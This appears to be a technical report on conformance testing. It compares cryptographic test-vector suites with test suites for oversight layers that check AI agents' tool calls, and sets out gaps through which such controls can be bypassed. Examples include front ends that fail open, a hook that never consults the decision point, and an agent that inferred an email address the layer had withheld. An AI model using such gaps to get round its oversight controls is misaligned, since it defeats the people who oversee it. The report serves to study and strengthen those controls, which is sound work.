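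The other serious error appeared when elliptic rejected the valid signature in a positive vector. The message in that vector has a kind of hash that occurs by chance about once in 4.3 billion messages. A tester trying ten random messages a second would need about 14 years, on average, to find one. Wycheproof's developers could include such a message because they had considered which hashes might cause trouble.

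The maintainers of elliptic fixed the first error the day they heard about it, but had not fixed the second by November 2025, more than a year after Trail of Bits reported it. Trail of Bits recommends that developers run the vectors automatically after every code change to catch such errors before users do.

Wycheproof changed in the same direction after Google and C2SP, a community project for cryptographic specifications, moved it to community maintenance in 2024. The new maintainers removed its harnesses for testing particular libraries. C2SP explains that outside testing finds a flaw only after a library's developers have added it to their code, and perhaps released it. The maintainers now concentrate on the vectors and leave each library's developers to run them.

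By November 2026, the collection included vectors for ML-KEM and for ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum signature standard. Users also contribute vectors. BoringSSL, a library that Chrome and Android use, imported signature vectors that its own developers had contributed to the collection (*Update Wycheproof test vectors*). The standard library of the programming language Go (2026) includes Wycheproof's vectors for a common type of signature in its tests.

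A suite built this way improves with every failure added to it, but it will catch a new kind of failure only if an existing vector happens to trigger it or someone anticipates the mistake. For example, one community collection for ML-KEM includes vectors for code that stops comparing two strings of data when it reaches a zero byte, a plausible mistake in C that random tests would expose only about once in 65,536 attempts. Anticipating such mistakes takes someone who knows both the algorithm and how programmers tend to get it wrong. Cryptographers can learn from decades of published bugs, but developers of oversight layers for AI agents have very few to study.

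### Crucible and the post-quantum libraries

In March 2026, Symbolic Software published *Crucible*, a test suite for ML-KEM and ML-DSA based on bugs the company had found while auditing cryptographic code. Some of those bugs were in libraries that their suppliers advertised as formally verified. Crucible has 129 tests, 78 for ML-KEM and 51 for ML-DSA. Each is labelled with the kind of bug it is meant to detect and the part of the standard it checks.

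Symbolic Software ran the suite on 15 implementations, including Amazon's, Cloudflare's and Go's. It found two conformance gaps and no security vulnerabilities.

The more common gap was a missing check on public keys. An ML-KEM public key is a list of numbers, each stored in 12 bits. Twelve bits can represent any number from 0 to 4,095, but the standard requires software to reject a key that contains a number above 3,328. Three libraries accepted such a key, though these may not be independent failures, since one library is a set of Rust bindings to another. Symbolic Software attributes the problem to original code that predates the check, which NIST added while standardizing the algorithm.

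The other gap was in Bouncy Castle, a Java library, which accepted a private key one byte too short. Both gaps were failures to reject invalid input. Positive vectors could never have revealed them, because a correct key generator never produces an out-of-range number or a key of the wrong length.

Many of the tests did not run, which weakens the clean results as evidence. Crucible can test an internal step of the algorithm only if the library lets outside code call that step, and most libraries don't.

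| ML-KEM implementation | Passed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible's own reference version | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux | 54 | 0 | 24 |
| Kyber-K2SO (Symbolic Software) | 54 | 0 | 24 |
| AWS-LC, CIRCL, liboqs and wolfCrypt (each) | 33 | 0 | 45 |
| Go standard library | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| mlkem-native and itzmeanjan (each) | 21 | 0 | 45 |
| Bouncy Castle | 25 | 2 | 45 |
| pq-crystals and PQClean (each) | 19 | 2 | 45 |
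| pqcrypto | 21 | 6 | 45 |

For 11 of the 14 ML-KEM implementations, Symbolic Software had to skip 45 of the 78 tests. Some rows of results add up to less than 78 because the firm left out errors from harnesses that supported only one version of the algorithm. The skipped tests covered internal arithmetic and sampling, where the firm had expected to find some of the bugs that prompted the project. Other tests would usually catch a major error there because it would spoil the final output, but they might miss a rounding error that affects only rare inputs.

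Symbolic Software included its own library, Kyber-K2SO, among those it tested, and disclosed the connection. Kyber-K2SO passed every test that ran. However, the firm wrote both the tests and the library, so it knew which mistakes it had already dealt with. Crucible is open source, so competitors can repeat the tests and add their own.

A clean result also covers only the algorithms in the suite. The library wolfCrypt passed all 33 ML-KEM tests that it could run. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC* (2026) records that, in the same month, an AI model found a flaw elsewhere in wolfSSL, the same developer's software, that could let someone bypass a signature check. The developer released a fix in May.

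### The same check at a second entrance

Cloudflare's CIRCL library had no failures in Crucible, and it correctly rejects a public key that contains an out-of-range number. But an ML-KEM private key in its full form contains a copy of the public key, and CIRCL does not check that copy for out-of-range numbers.

*Roughly one in twelve*, a 2026 comparison of five ML-KEM libraries, ran about 181 million rounds of differential testing and found that CIRCL accepted a private key that other software would reject. It found no other disagreement of this kind.

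The gap came from two individually reasonable changes. One added a strict routine for reading public keys but left the older, more lenient routine in place. The other added a different check to the code for importing private keys, but that code still used the lenient routine. Cloudflare declined to change this and advised users to store private keys in a shorter form that avoids the problem. The comparison's author does not consider the gap a vulnerability either, since an attacker who could plant such a key could replace the whole key instead. The gap could still cause trouble when an organisation moves keys between libraries with different rules for which keys are valid.

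The 181 million comparisons were less thorough than readers might expect from the total. The program that generated the inputs could not track which parts of the C libraries it had reached, and it stopped finding new behaviour after about a minute of each three-minute run. A later test of three of the libraries, which could track this, ran for a day and made about 1.47 billion comparisons. It found no incorrect outputs, though the libraries again differed in which private keys they accepted. If the developers of all the libraries had misread the standard in the same way, neither method could have revealed the mistake.

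Suitable negative tests for the public-key check already existed when CIRCL's developers made these changes, or appeared soon afterwards. NIST's suite now has one, but developers must request it, and neither CIRCL's nor Go's developers had done so. A community collection covers every out-of-range number, but neither project included it in its automatic tests. Those vectors would expose CIRCL's gap only if developers ran them through the private-key import code, because the public-key code already gives the right answer.

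## What do today's test suites for agent oversight layers check?

Test suites for agent oversight layers are much newer than NIST's. Most date from 2026, and several test products against specifications that are still drafts. A typical test consists of a policy, a tool call and the expected decision. Such tests work well for checking individual decisions. But the specifications also contain guarantees about every call an agent might make, and passing a set of examples supports those guarantees without proving them.

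### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* describes the test suite for the Agent Governance Toolkit, the company's oversight layer. The suite has nine test files. Each test is labeled with the number of the specification section it checks, so developers can tell which rule was broken when a test fails.

Microsoft divides the files into three cumulative levels. Baseline has two, for the policy engine (the toolkit's decision point) and the audit log. Standard adds four, for agents' cryptographic identities, trust between agents, tool calls that pass through a gateway, and adapters for agent frameworks. Advanced adds three, for isolated execution, a fast path for decisions, and service reliability. Microsoft intends Advanced for cases where a regulator or business partner cannot trust the operator.

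Baseline has six requirements, and Microsoft accepts a claim of governance only if all six are met. Each requirement combines something a single test can check with a claim about all cases.

| Requirement | What one test can check | What the requirement claims |
|---|---|---|
| B-1: interception | This tool call reached the policy check before it ran | No tool call can take another path |
| B-2: determinism | This request got the same decision every time | No request ever gets two different decisions under one policy |
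| B-3: set of decisions | This request got the right one of five permitted answers | No other answer ever appears |
| B-4: tamper-evident log | The verifier noticed this altered record | The verifier would notice any altered record |
| B-5: refusal on error | This error led to a DENY and a log entry | No evaluation error ever leads to an ALLOW |
| B-6: inherited denials | This child policy could not lift this parent policy's denial | No child policy can lift any parent's denial |

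Five well-chosen requests can test much of B-3, because they can produce all five permitted answers (ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP and DEFER). The last two can send a call to a person for approval. A programmer can also store the decision in a data type that has only five possible values, which rules out a sixth more firmly than any test.

B-5 is nearly as easy to test. A tester can damage a policy file or force the evaluator to raise an exception, then check for the DENY and the log entry. A small policy engine has a limited number of places where evaluation can fail, so a tester can try most of them. But the requirement covers only errors during evaluation, not a decision point that has crashed and returns nothing.

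Altering a handful of records is a fairly convincing test of B-4, because the same code checks every link in the chain. The requirement does not cover missing records, so a layer could meet B-4 and still lose its newest events unnoticed, as Oathpost did in Shaw's crash experiments.

B-2 needs more careful testing than it seems to, because when the input includes counts of recent calls, as in Oathpost, two identical searches may rightly get different decisions. A tester has to keep those counts fixed before treating a difference as an error. Reading the code may be quicker, since an engine that uses no random numbers, clock or language model has few ways to be inconsistent.

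B-6 is difficult because there are so many possible policies. A program can generate thousands of parent and child pairs and look for one in which the child gains something. The merging code is also small enough that a proof is realistic, and Millstone and colleagues proved a similar property for the model behind their own layer.

B-1 is harder to test than all of these because it covers the customer's deployment as well as Microsoft's code. Microsoft's suite has a test named for mandatory interception, but such a test has to start with a tool call on a route its programmer knows about. If a customer later connects a new tool without using the adapter, the suite's results won't change. The Standard level has the same problem because it forbids "ungoverned tool paths" at the gateway. In a newer version of the toolkit's policy layer, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* explicitly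 leaves interception to the host program, which calls the decision point at defined places and enforces the answer.

The suite is also less settled than its version number, 1.0, suggests. Most of the Baseline requirements come from Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), which is a draft, as is Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* lists the possible decisions as allow, deny, audit and block, which would fail B-3, though the tutorial may describe a different version.

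Coverage is also uneven. A third-party guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, counts 992 conformance tests, of which 157 concern auditing and only 68 the policy engine. Microsoft lists its TypeScript and .NET versions at the Standard level, but the tests it names cover three specifications for TypeScript and two for .NET. Neither set covers the audit log, which even the Baseline level requires. The published commands run the tests on Microsoft's own Python packages, and it is less clear how developers of other implementations should run them.

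Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit governs what agents do, not what they think or say. It does not detect invented content in a call to a permitted tool, or a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. An implementation could pass all nine files and still have both gaps.

### The Model Context Protocol suite

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The application runs a client, and each provider of tools runs a server. Many agents make their tool calls over MCP. The protocol is not an oversight layer, but a gateway that checks those calls has to follow it when communicating with both the client and the server.

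Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* explains how the tests run. To test a client, the framework starts a test server, launches the client with that server's address, records the messages and checks them against the specification. To test a server, it connects as a client, sends requests and checks the replies. The framework needs only a command to launch the client or an address for the server, so it works with implementations in any programming language.

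Each scenario covers one kind of exchange. Client scenarios include the opening handshake, a tool call and several parts of OAuth (a standard way to give a program limited access to an account). Server scenarios include the handshake, listing and calling tools, and supplying data and prompts. Some scenarios also simulate attacks, according to *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, a talk by an Anthropic engineer (Carleton, 2026).

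MCP conformance tests don't check whether a tool call should go ahead. MCP defines how a client requests a call and how the server replies, but lets the operator decide which calls to permit. A server that runs every valid request it receives can therefore pass.

The results help determine the tier of each software development kit (SDK), a library that programmers use to build clients and servers. The Model Context Protocol project released the tests in January 2026 and scheduled the first tiers for publication a month later. The project's *SDK Tiers* requires a 100% pass rate for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, with no minimum for Tier 3. The tiers also depend on maintenance. Tier 1 maintainers, for example, must fix critical bugs within seven days. If tests on a kit's stable release fail continuously for four weeks, the responsible working group may move the kit to a lower tier. In mid-2026,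 four kits were in Tier 1, including those for Python, TypeScript and Go.

A kit can score 100% without passing every test in the suite, because the calculation leaves out pending and skipped tests, experimental features, most tests of compatibility with older versions, and any test whose correctness is in dispute. Most of these exclusions are sensible, since a kit shouldn't lose its tier over a faulty test, but anyone relying on the figure needs to know which tests counted.

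A single label can cover very different results, as the official PHP kit shows. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit in which the kit passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 failures, 38 were in authorisation, where the kit failed all but one scenario. The kit is in Tier 3 partly because of these failures and partly because it has never had a stable release.

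The PHP maintainers had already listed these failures in the test framework's file of expected failures. Listed failures do not stop the kit's automatic build, but a new failure or a listed test that passes does, so maintainers have to keep the list current. This is a practical way to catch regressions, but a successful build is evidence of conformance only if the list is empty.

The 80% threshold has a similar weakness because the pass rate weights every test equally. With 50 client tests, a kit could fail ten, all of them in authorisation, and still reach Tier 2.

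### Tests as a condition for changing the protocol

A suite falls behind if its specification changes and nobody writes new tests. SEP-2484, a Model Context Protocol proposal, warns that a software development kit could then be "100% compliant" while lacking major features. The project also reported that tests written late sometimes revealed disagreements between kits that both claimed to comply.

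SEP-2484 dates from March 2026 and is now in force. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal that changes the protocol's observable behaviour cannot become final until the suite has a scenario for it and a reference implementation passes that scenario. The proposal must also have a traceability file that lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in it, each with the check that covers it or a reason for having none.

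The traceability file is probably the most useful idea in the scheme, because it shows what the suite leaves out. If a proposal has ten mandatory rules and eight exclusions, a reader can see that the test covers very little. The project expects the proposal's sponsor to ask why so much is excluded. NIST's and Microsoft's suites would benefit from something similar.

The rule has limits. Violating a SHOULD requirement produces only a warning, and optional features need no entry in the file. Proposals that became final before the rule took effect need no new tests, so older parts of the protocol may have gaps in test coverage that no file records. When a test and the specification disagree, the test counts as faulty.

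Some proposals are exempt because they have no observable behaviour to test. Model Context Protocol's example is recommendations for hardening an implementation, which means making it more difficult to attack or limiting the damage if an attack succeeds. Such a recommendation might be to encrypt stored credentials or run a tool server with few privileges. The tester at the other end of the connection would receive the same messages whether or not the server followed this advice, so no scenario of this type could detect the difference.

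Testers can check security measures that affect messages. For instance, one adopted proposal recommends that authorisation replies identify the server that issued them. Model Context Protocol treats behaviour as testable only if another party can detect it in messages, connections or the output of a local process. It requires security tests only where a proposal's own mandatory rules call for them.

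The exemption is reasonable for a protocol, whose main purpose is to let different products work together, but it would be a poor model for an oversight layer. Whether a mechanism meets Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with it depends largely on where credentials and policy files are stored and who can write to them, and little of that appears in any message. A laboratory would therefore have to inspect the installed system as well as exchange messages with it.

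### Two smaller specifications with graded levels

The Agent Identity Protocol describes a proxy that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy file, and its test suite tests policy decisions directly. One test vector supplies a policy that permits only a file-reading tool, then sends a request to delete a file. The implementation must return BLOCK and the error code for a refused permission, and mark the request as a violation.

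That last field lets a tester distinguish observe mode from a broken layer. In the protocol's version of observe mode, called monitor mode, the proxy should let a forbidden call through and log a violation. A test vector can check for both because it has separate fields for the decision and the violation.

The suite has five cumulative levels. Basic covers lists of permitted tools, refusal by default and error codes. Full adds argument checks, rate limits, removal of secrets from messages, and text that can be encoded in more than one way. Extended adds human approval, including what happens when nobody answers in time. Identity covers the tokens that identify an agent, and Server covers validation over a network.

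The protocol's specifications are alpha versions, and its Identity and Server levels are still in development. The project lists one implementation, its own reference proxy, which is meant to meet the Full and Extended levels. It asks contributors to make sure this proxy passes any test vector they add. That will catch mistakes in new vectors, but it could also keep out a correct vector that exposes a fault in the proxy. The designers' own test vectors in the SHA-3 competition had a related weakness.

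ACGP, a protocol for supervising agents, is broader and depends more on judgment. Its decision component scores an action on five dimensions, such as reasoning quality and tool safety, and combines the scores into a weighted average. The average determines which of five responses the action gets, from "ok" to "halt", unless a separate rule called a tripwire overrides it. In one test vector from ACGP's *Conformance* (2026), an action scores 0.95 out of 1, but the required response is "halt" because a tripwire has detected secrets in the output.

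Some scores can come from components whose answers vary, such as language models, so ACGP fixes the scores in its test vectors and tests only what the implementation does with them. An implementation can therefore pass even if its scorer rates dangerous actions as safe.

One of the example vectors in the specification appears to be wrong. It gives five scores with their weights and requires a result of 0.8825. The weighted average is:

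0.25 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.89 = 0.8860

ACGP allows a difference of only 0.0001, so an implementation that did this sum correctly would fail. A telecommunications laboratory would record that failure as a test case error. Another ACGP example, which has one score missing, does match a weighted average of the remaining four.

ACGP is also in alpha, at version 1.0.0-alpha.2 of March 2026. Implementers can claim only one profile, Standard, which requires a 100% pass rate. They can add a badge for controls that regulated industries need. The specification describes a stricter Safety-Critical profile but does not yet allow anyone to claim it.

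The Standard profile is more lenient than Microsoft's Baseline when something breaks. If the decision component is unavailable, the vectors allow three fallbacks: refuse the call, allow and log it, or reuse an earlier decision. A layer that fails open can therefore conform if its configuration specifies that fallback. The profile requires a hash chain for the log, but requires safeguards against losing records in a crash only if the implementer wants the badge.

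### Conformance tests in two research papers

Researchers have also used conformance tests to support claims about particular designs. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) tests Rel(AI)Build, a system for managing the files that define coding agents. Each definition contains an agent's instructions, its permission level and the tools it may use. Rel(AI)Build checks the definition and translates it into the formats of seven coding tools, including Cursor and Claude Code.

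Madatha first translated 237 definitions into all seven formats and found no formatting errors. Madatha then ran negative tests with 45 deliberate violations, all of which Rel(AI)Build caught. Ten altered a file after the system had recorded its fingerprint, 15 gave a low-privilege agent a tool that its level forbids, and 20 used commands or file paths that match a blocklist.

Madatha warns against reading much into this perfect score, which shows that "hand-written detectors match inputs constructed to be detected". This is clearest in the blocklist tests. Madatha built their 20 inputs to match patterns already on the list, so they could not reveal a harmful command that the list omits. The tests can catch a broken detector, but they don't estimate how many real violations the system would stop.

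The translation tests show that the permissions appear correctly in each output file, but enforcing them is up to the coding tool. According to Madatha, four of the seven tools (Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro) enforce these permissions little or not at all while the agent runs. A definition can therefore pass every test and still leave the agent unrestricted.

Millstone and colleagues went further and tested their conformance suite itself. The suite checks whether the released code makes the decisions that their formal model requires, and covers 25 obligations in a grid of 352 cells. People wrote the expected results for complete requests and responses, including failures. Other tests check general properties, such as whether reordering the rules leaves the decision unchanged.

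The researchers then used mutation testing, making small deliberate changes to the layer's code to see whether the tests would detect them. The tests caught all 23 changes that affected the layer's behaviour. Two others changed no result in the grid. These mutations were bugs in the layer itself, unlike Madatha's violations, which were bad inputs that the layer should reject. Catching all 23 is good evidence that the tests can detect mistakes of those types, which a high pass rate alone does not provide.

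Millstone and colleagues started their benchmark only after the code had passed. The benchmark tested how the layer changes what agents receive and do, and whether they can still finish their work. They write that "Benchmark success cannot cure a conformance failure". A layer that handles one call wrongly might still block every attack in a benchmark if the agents never try that call.

The benchmark had 3,621 trials with four language models and simulated versions of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Among agents with written safety instructions, the failure rate fell from 57.6% without the layer to 0.2% with it. Task completion also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, largely because the policy prohibited some of the tasks.

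The benchmark exposed two problems that the conformance suite had missed. In four of 1,065 trials with the full layer, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the layer had correctly withheld. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the organisation's usual address format. This would not fail any conformance test, because the layer had followed its specification.

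The other problem was a software fault. In 116 trials, the simulated business system could not properly process a query after the layer had added conditions to it, so it fell back to a cruder method. In 65 of them, the search was too broad. This broke an assumption of the formal model, on a path the conformance suite does not cover. Excluding those trials barely changed the overall result, but the fault shows why it helps to run the whole system even after the layer has passed its own tests.

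### The suites compared

The last column lists the limits that the test writers acknowledge in their tests or in the system under test. Model Context Protocol has a dedicated Conformance Testing project for its suite. In the other five cases, the people who wrote the tests also wrote the specification or built the system.

| Suite | Who wrote it | What it tests | What it leaves untested, by its authors' account |
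|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | Microsoft | Policy decisions, audit log, agent identity, gateway, isolation | The agent's reasoning; invented content in permitted calls; harmful sequences of permitted calls |
| MCP conformance suite | Model Context Protocol | Messages between clients and servers, including authorisation | Hardening and other behaviour that the other party cannot observe |
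| Agent Identity Protocol suite | Agent Identity Protocol | Policy decisions, error codes, argument checks, human approval | Identity tokens and network validation, both still in development |
| ACGP Standard suite | ACGP | Messages, score arithmetic, tripwires, fallbacks, logging | Variation in the scorers' output; evaluation timeouts; Safety-Critical claims |
| Rel(AI)Build tests | Madatha | File integrity, permission levels, blocklist, order of work phases | Effectiveness in real use; enforcement by the coding tools |
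| Out-of-band enforcement tests | Millstone and colleagues | Decisions and changes to requests and responses, over HTTP | The query fallback; resuming calls after approval; limits across several calls; MCP connections |

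## Does one policy have the same effect at every interception point?

An operator may use several interception points at once, for extra protection or because different agents allow interception in different places. The operator writes one policy and expects it to have the same effect at every point. Most of the suites described so far can't test this, because they send each request to one place and check the answer. In November 2026, Shaw tested Oathpost by sending the same cases through all four of its interception points.

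A policy can fail to have its intended effect in three ways. A front end may describe the action wrongly, for instance by dropping an argument. It may describe the action correctly but mishandle the decision, by forwarding a denied call or failing to record it. Or the decision logic may be wrong, in which case every interception point gives the same wrong answer and comparing them won't expose the error.

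In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report a translation error in their own library for enforcing rules on agents. One part of the library described the agent's state as nested data, and another used a flat list of names. A rule about personal data in the output worked when the library enforced it, but always came out false when the library measured compliance. The rule therefore had two different compliance rates, and nothing raised an error.

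### Two engines behind one decision point

Oathpost's wrapper, tool gateway, network proxy and coding-agent hook all send their descriptions to the same decision point. It evaluates each description twice, once with a Python program and once with Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine running hand-written rules in its own language, Rego. Both engines work from the same policy file.

If the engines disagree about which rules a call fails, the decision point returns an error instead of a decision. This is a form of N-version programming, in which developers write several versions of a program and compare their outputs to catch mistakes.

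Shaw describes this as failing closed, which is true of the decision point. But Oathpost's front ends fail open by default, so if an operator keeps that setting, a disagreement between the engines could let the call through.

The decision point can also return argument rewrites, which are changes the front end must make to a call before forwarding it, such as removing an access key. It takes these rewrites only from the Python engine and doesn't check whether the other engine would have made the same changes.

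### What counts as the same

Shaw tests two properties. The first, "same answer", applies to every case c that a front end f can carry:

outcome(f, c) = outcome(wrapper, c)

The outcome has eight parts, including the decision, what happened to the action, the result of every rule in order, the argument rewrites and the policy version. Two front ends that both return DENY for different reasons therefore have different outcomes.

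The second property, "same evidence", requires each call to leave exactly one decision event in the audit log. The event must match what the front end sent and what the decision point returned. The front end must also have acted on the returned decision, running the tool only if the decision in effect was ALLOW.

To check all this, the suite has an adapter for each interception point, which is test code that presents a case there. A recorder on the connection to the decision point captures each request and response, and a stand-in for the tool records whether it ran. The suite compares these records with the audit log and with what the caller received, so it doesn't have to rely on the front end's own report. A telecommunications laboratory would call the recorder and the stand-in points of control and observation.

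The wrapper is the baseline, but its adapter doesn't run the wrapper. Instead, it sends the request the wrapper should build. The study therefore tests three real front ends against a reference, and could miss a mistake in the wrapper's own code.

Some front ends can't represent every case. A web request, for example, has no field for the chain of people and agents on whose behalf a call is made. If an adapter can't present a case without changing the case's meaning, it skips the case. The suite then lists the case as "not expressible" at that interception point, gives a reason, and never counts it as agreement. A run can't be judged "conformant" while a required interception point is unmeasured, unless the tester waives that point by name.

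Without this rule, the adapter could send a simplified version of the case to both front ends. They would probably agree, and the report would show a misleading success because the original case had not been tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly list, in their library's documentation, the places where the library cannot enforce a rule, so that nobody assumes uniform coverage.

### Agreement, and one defect

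Oathpost ships with 186 cases, including a failing example for each of 25 rules. Many have an expected result, meaning the decision and failing rules that the author intended. Shaw generated 1,360 more by combining the policy's rules with inputs that programs are known to interpret differently. Of these, 784 vary the destination of a call. The generated cases have no expected result and test only for consistency between the front ends and between the engines. Six of the packaged cases can run only inside the engines, which leaves 1,540 for the comparison.

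Wherever a front end could carry a case, its outcome matched the baseline. Each full run included 1,865 of these comparisons: 345 at the tool gateway, 1,173 at the network proxy and 347 at the coding-agent hook. Each full run also included 15,146 checks of the evidence, which found exactly one matching event per decided call. Shaw ran the packaged cases five times and the full set three times, with identical outcomes each time.

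This agreement is less surprising than it may seem, because all the front ends use one decision point. Shaw confirmed that changing only the label for the interception point never changed the decision, so two front ends that send the same description of a call will get the same decision. The comparisons mainly show that the front ends translate calls correctly, and they show this only for the kinds of call in the test set.

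Consistency is harder when a language model makes the decision. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran, 2026) gave 11 model-based guards the same actions in different written forms. Four of five guards built for agents became much more likely to block harmless actions when these were written as shell commands, with false-positive rates rising by 21 to 47 percentage points on one benchmark. The most capable general models barely changed. The effect disappeared when the commands were converted back into standard tool calls before reaching the guard. Oathpost's front ends do something similar by turning every call into the same structured description.

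Shaw's comparison covers calls to a tool, but translation can also fail when the result comes back. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) sent 18 prepared tool results through four Python integrations for agents. In 13 combinations of result and task, the integration lost or changed something that the receiving program needed, such as the fact that the tool had reported an error. The messages were valid, so a test of the protocol alone would have passed.

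Shaw's study found one defect, which appeared in five of the generated cases. For certain unusual argument values, the coding-agent hook never consulted the decision point. The fault was in a preliminary check that relied on a wrong assumption about what the decision point would accept. The policy and both engines were correct.

In a session set to fail closed, the hook refused these calls but gave the wrong reason and left no decision record. It would also refuse a call that the policy permits. In a session set to fail open, Oathpost neither stopped the call nor recorded a decision, and only a counter of missing records went up. The coding agent's own permission settings would then determine whether the call ran. Shaw tested the hook by itself, with a stand-in for the decision point, so the study does not show a real agent completing a forbidden action.

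None of the packaged cases contained such a value. Oathpost had an earlier test with such values, but it compared only the wrapper and the network proxy. Similarly, Cloudflare's CIRCL library had a suitable test, but nobody had applied it at the second entry point. A tester who adds an unusual input for one interception point should run it at the others too.

### What the front ends could not carry

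The 1,865 comparisons are spread very unevenly across the policy. The table groups cases by what the rule concerns and shows how many each front end could present to the decision point and get a decision on.

| Subject of the rules | Cases | Tool gateway | Network proxy | Coding-agent hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of the call | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
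| Arguments | 266 | 266 | 266 | 261 |
| Permitted tools | 35 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Number and repetition of calls | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Identity of the caller | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **All** | **1,540** | **345** | **1,173** | **347** |

The study provides good evidence about argument limits at the tool gateway and the hook, but almost none about destinations there. It barely tests delegation rules at any of the three interception points.

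Some of these gaps come from the product. Each front end identifies callers by one method, fixed when the operator installs it. None of the three passes on a credential's expiry date, so a rule against expired credentials has no date to check. The network proxy also doesn't accept a caller's claim about a name's address, because it looks up the address itself. This restriction is sensible, but it makes some cases untestable there. Limits of this type account for all 367 missing cases at the proxy, 317 at the tool gateway and 331 at the hook.

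The other gaps are larger, at 878 cases for the gateway and 857 for the hook, and exist only because of how Shaw set up the test adapters. The gateway can apply destination rules to individual tools, but its adapter configures none. The hook can work out a file path or web address from a coding agent's built-in tools, but its adapter presents every tool as an external one. Better adapters could run many of these cases without any change to Oathpost. Shaw separated the two kinds of gap by reading the source code, so nobody yet knows whether the front ends would agree on the cases that the adapters left out.

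The difference matters to an operator because a product limit means that a rule may never take effect at that interception point, regardless of the test results, while an adapter limit means that the rule may work but nobody has checked. Shaw proposes a check at installation that lists, for each rule in a policy, the interception points where it can ever apply. This check would have warned the research assistant's operator that the list of permitted destinations has no effect behind a gateway that reports no destination.

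The percentages are a poor guide to how much of a real company's policy each front end can enforce. The hook could carry 49% of the packaged cases that can run through the decision point (88 of 180), but 23% of the full set, because Shaw generated so many destination and delegation cases. The cases are also synthetic, and the policy was written for the tests. A company whose rules mostly limit arguments would see far fewer gaps, and one that depends on destination lists would see more.

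Decisions also take longer at some interception points than at others. On Shaw's laptop, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds through the baseline, 43.9 through the hook, 54.7 through the network proxy and 91.8 through the tool gateway. These times show the order on one development build, and a production system could be much faster.

### Breaking the front ends on purpose

When a suite reports no differences, the software may be correct, or the suite may be unable to detect mistakes. Fault injection helps to tell these apart. The tester deliberately breaks something and checks whether the suite reports it.

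Shaw injected ten types of fault, one at a time, at each of the three front ends, and ran the packaged cases each time. Four types affected the exchange with the decision point or the action that followed: forwarding a denied call, refusing an allowed one, dropping the arguments and dropping the destination. The other six falsified the result the front end reported, for example by reversing the decision or changing the risk level.

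The suite flagged all 2,660 pairs of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference, and it flagged none in a control run without faults. But 1,836 of those pairs (69%) involve a falsified result, and the suite could hardly have missed these because it compares the very fields that the faults change. The list of faults also comes from the suite's own self-test, so the perfect score shows that the suite catches the faults its author designed it to catch, not how many unforeseen mistakes it would find.

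A tester who compares only the policy's decisions can miss a dropped argument. Suppose the research assistant asks for 10 results, and a faulty front end removes that limit from its description of the request. The policy caps results at 100, so the decision could be ALLOW with or without the argument. But the same front end would later let through a request for 500 results, which exceeds the cap.

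In Shaw's experiment, 97 of 217 dropped-argument faults left the outcome unchanged. The suite caught them only because it compared the recorded request with what the caller had supplied. For dropped destinations, comparing outcomes flagged 46 of 131 cases, while comparing requests flagged all of them. Recording the request takes little effort and exposes the error before a policy depends on the missing information. The vectors for agent oversight layers described earlier that check only a decision cannot catch the error this early.

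### Small changes to the code

Mutation testing, which Millstone and colleagues used on their own suite, changes the program itself. Each altered copy is called a mutant. For example, one mutant might replace "at most 100" with "less than 100". Tests "kill" a mutant if any result changes; otherwise, it survives. A test vector with a limit of exactly 100 would kill the mutant in this example, but a suite that tried only 10 and 500 would not.

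Shaw made 149 mutants of the front ends and ran the packaged cases on each. The suite detected 76 and missed 73. Most of the 76 were easy to detect because the front end got no decision at all. This happened in 55 of them, usually because the change had deleted a required field and the decision point rejected the request. Another 13 changed a decision, a rule result or what happened to the call. Only the evidence checks caught the remaining eight, which included a front end that returned the original arguments instead of the rewritten ones. If the rewrite was meant to remove an access key, that front end would have sent the key out while the log showed a correct ALLOW.

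The survivors are harder to interpret, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. If one line checks for an empty value and the next line would reject an empty value anyway, deleting the first line changes nothing. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and no test can kill it. Testers therefore try to leave equivalent mutants out of the score:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

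No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is impossible in general. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies estimating that between 4% and 39% of all mutants are equivalent. If Shaw's front-end mutants fell in that range, between 6 and 58 of the 149 would be equivalent, and the score would be between 53% and 84%. Even at 84%, the suite would have missed 15 real changes in behaviour.

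Shaw sorted the survivors by reading the code. Many were in parts of the front ends that the adapters never run, or in fields that no rule uses. Shaw found two gaps that matter. The packaged cases would still pass if a front end stopped reporting on whose authority a call is made, or if the tool gateway dropped its delegation information. Some of the generated cases catch the missing authority, but no case catches the missing delegation information, because the gateway's adapter never sends any.

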